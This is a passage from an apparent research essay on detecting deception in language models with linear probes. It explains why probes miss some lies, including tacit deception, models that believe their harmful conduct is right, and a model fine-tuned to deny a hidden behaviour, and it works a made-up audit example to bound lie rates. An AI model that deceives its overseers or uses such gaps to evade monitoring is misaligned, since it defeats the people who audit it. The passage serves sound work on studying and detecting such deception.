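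Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. They take this difference as evidence that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. Haralambiev's experiments suggest that probes can also miss a model that regards its harmful conduct as right, which is another case without a lie.

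Labeling replies from the model's written reasoning helps with current models, because they usually write down their intention when they deceive in complicated ways. But this method labels a deceptive reply as honest if the model doesn't write about the deception, so a detector that responds only to written intentions would get a perfect score. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity in their own work. To show that a model lies, they must first detect its true belief in some other way, so they can test detectors only on lies they can already expose.

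Finally, there may be no explicit feature for a probe to find. A probe can work on new lies only if the model's internal states have something in common whenever it lies. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms by default. In their extreme example, a system stores every answer in a table, and nothing about the stored entries distinguishes the deceptive answers from the rest. Deception could also be tacit, as Lewis Smith, the paper's first author, had argued in 2024.

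This last explanation is the hardest to establish. Researchers would need good evidence that the replies are deceptive. They would also need to show that probes trained on many kinds of lie fail on each new kind, even though the probes pass positive controls. Those failures would still not distinguish a tacit disposition from separate explicit features for each kind of lie.

### What an auditor may write

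An auditor can draw a useful conclusion from a negative result by stating how often the probe catches lies of a known kind. Suppose that a probe flags 1% of honest replies, and that it flags 6 of 500 replies in an audit. If all 500 were honest, about 5 flags would be normal. Six flags are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate of up to about 2.4%. If s is the share of lies that the probe catches, the share of replies that are lies is then at most about

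(0.024 − 0.01) / (s − 0.01)

| Share of lies the probe catches | Upper limit on the share of replies that are lies |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 1% | No limit |

The same six flags can therefore support a fairly strong conclusion about one kind of lie and none about another. For this made-up audit, the auditor could write:

At layer 40, a linear probe flagged 6 of 500 replies to direct questions about the model's goals. Honest replies alone would produce about 5 flags. At the same threshold, the probe caught 73% of lies the model was prompted to tell, but only 5% of lies from a copy fine-tuned to deny a hidden behaviour. If the probe works equally well on these questions, at most about 2% of the replies were lies like the prompted ones. Lies like those from the fine-tuned copy could be much more common.

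The report should also list the model version, token position, training data and conversation format, because truth probes have failed after changes in training data and after changes in conversation format. An auditor who hasn't measured how often the test catches a kind of lie should state that the test sets no upper limit on how often that kind of lie occurs.

If a probe finds no sign of deception, that result does not justify reporting that the model is honest, or that "the model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". Cooney and colleagues call the hope that lie detectors can support claims this strong the "strong hope", and consider it well out of reach for current methods. Their "weak hope" is that detectors contribute to an audit alongside other tools, even if they respond only to something that goes along with lying. An auditor using a probe this way can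 report that it gave no reason for further investigation.

A probe's failure to detect deception also doesn't support the separate claim that the model has no feature for deception. Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A failed probe is relevant only to the first condition, and only to information that a probe of that kind can read. Yetman also leaves open whether the conditions are necessary, so an auditor could use them to argue that a model represents deception, but not that it doesn't.
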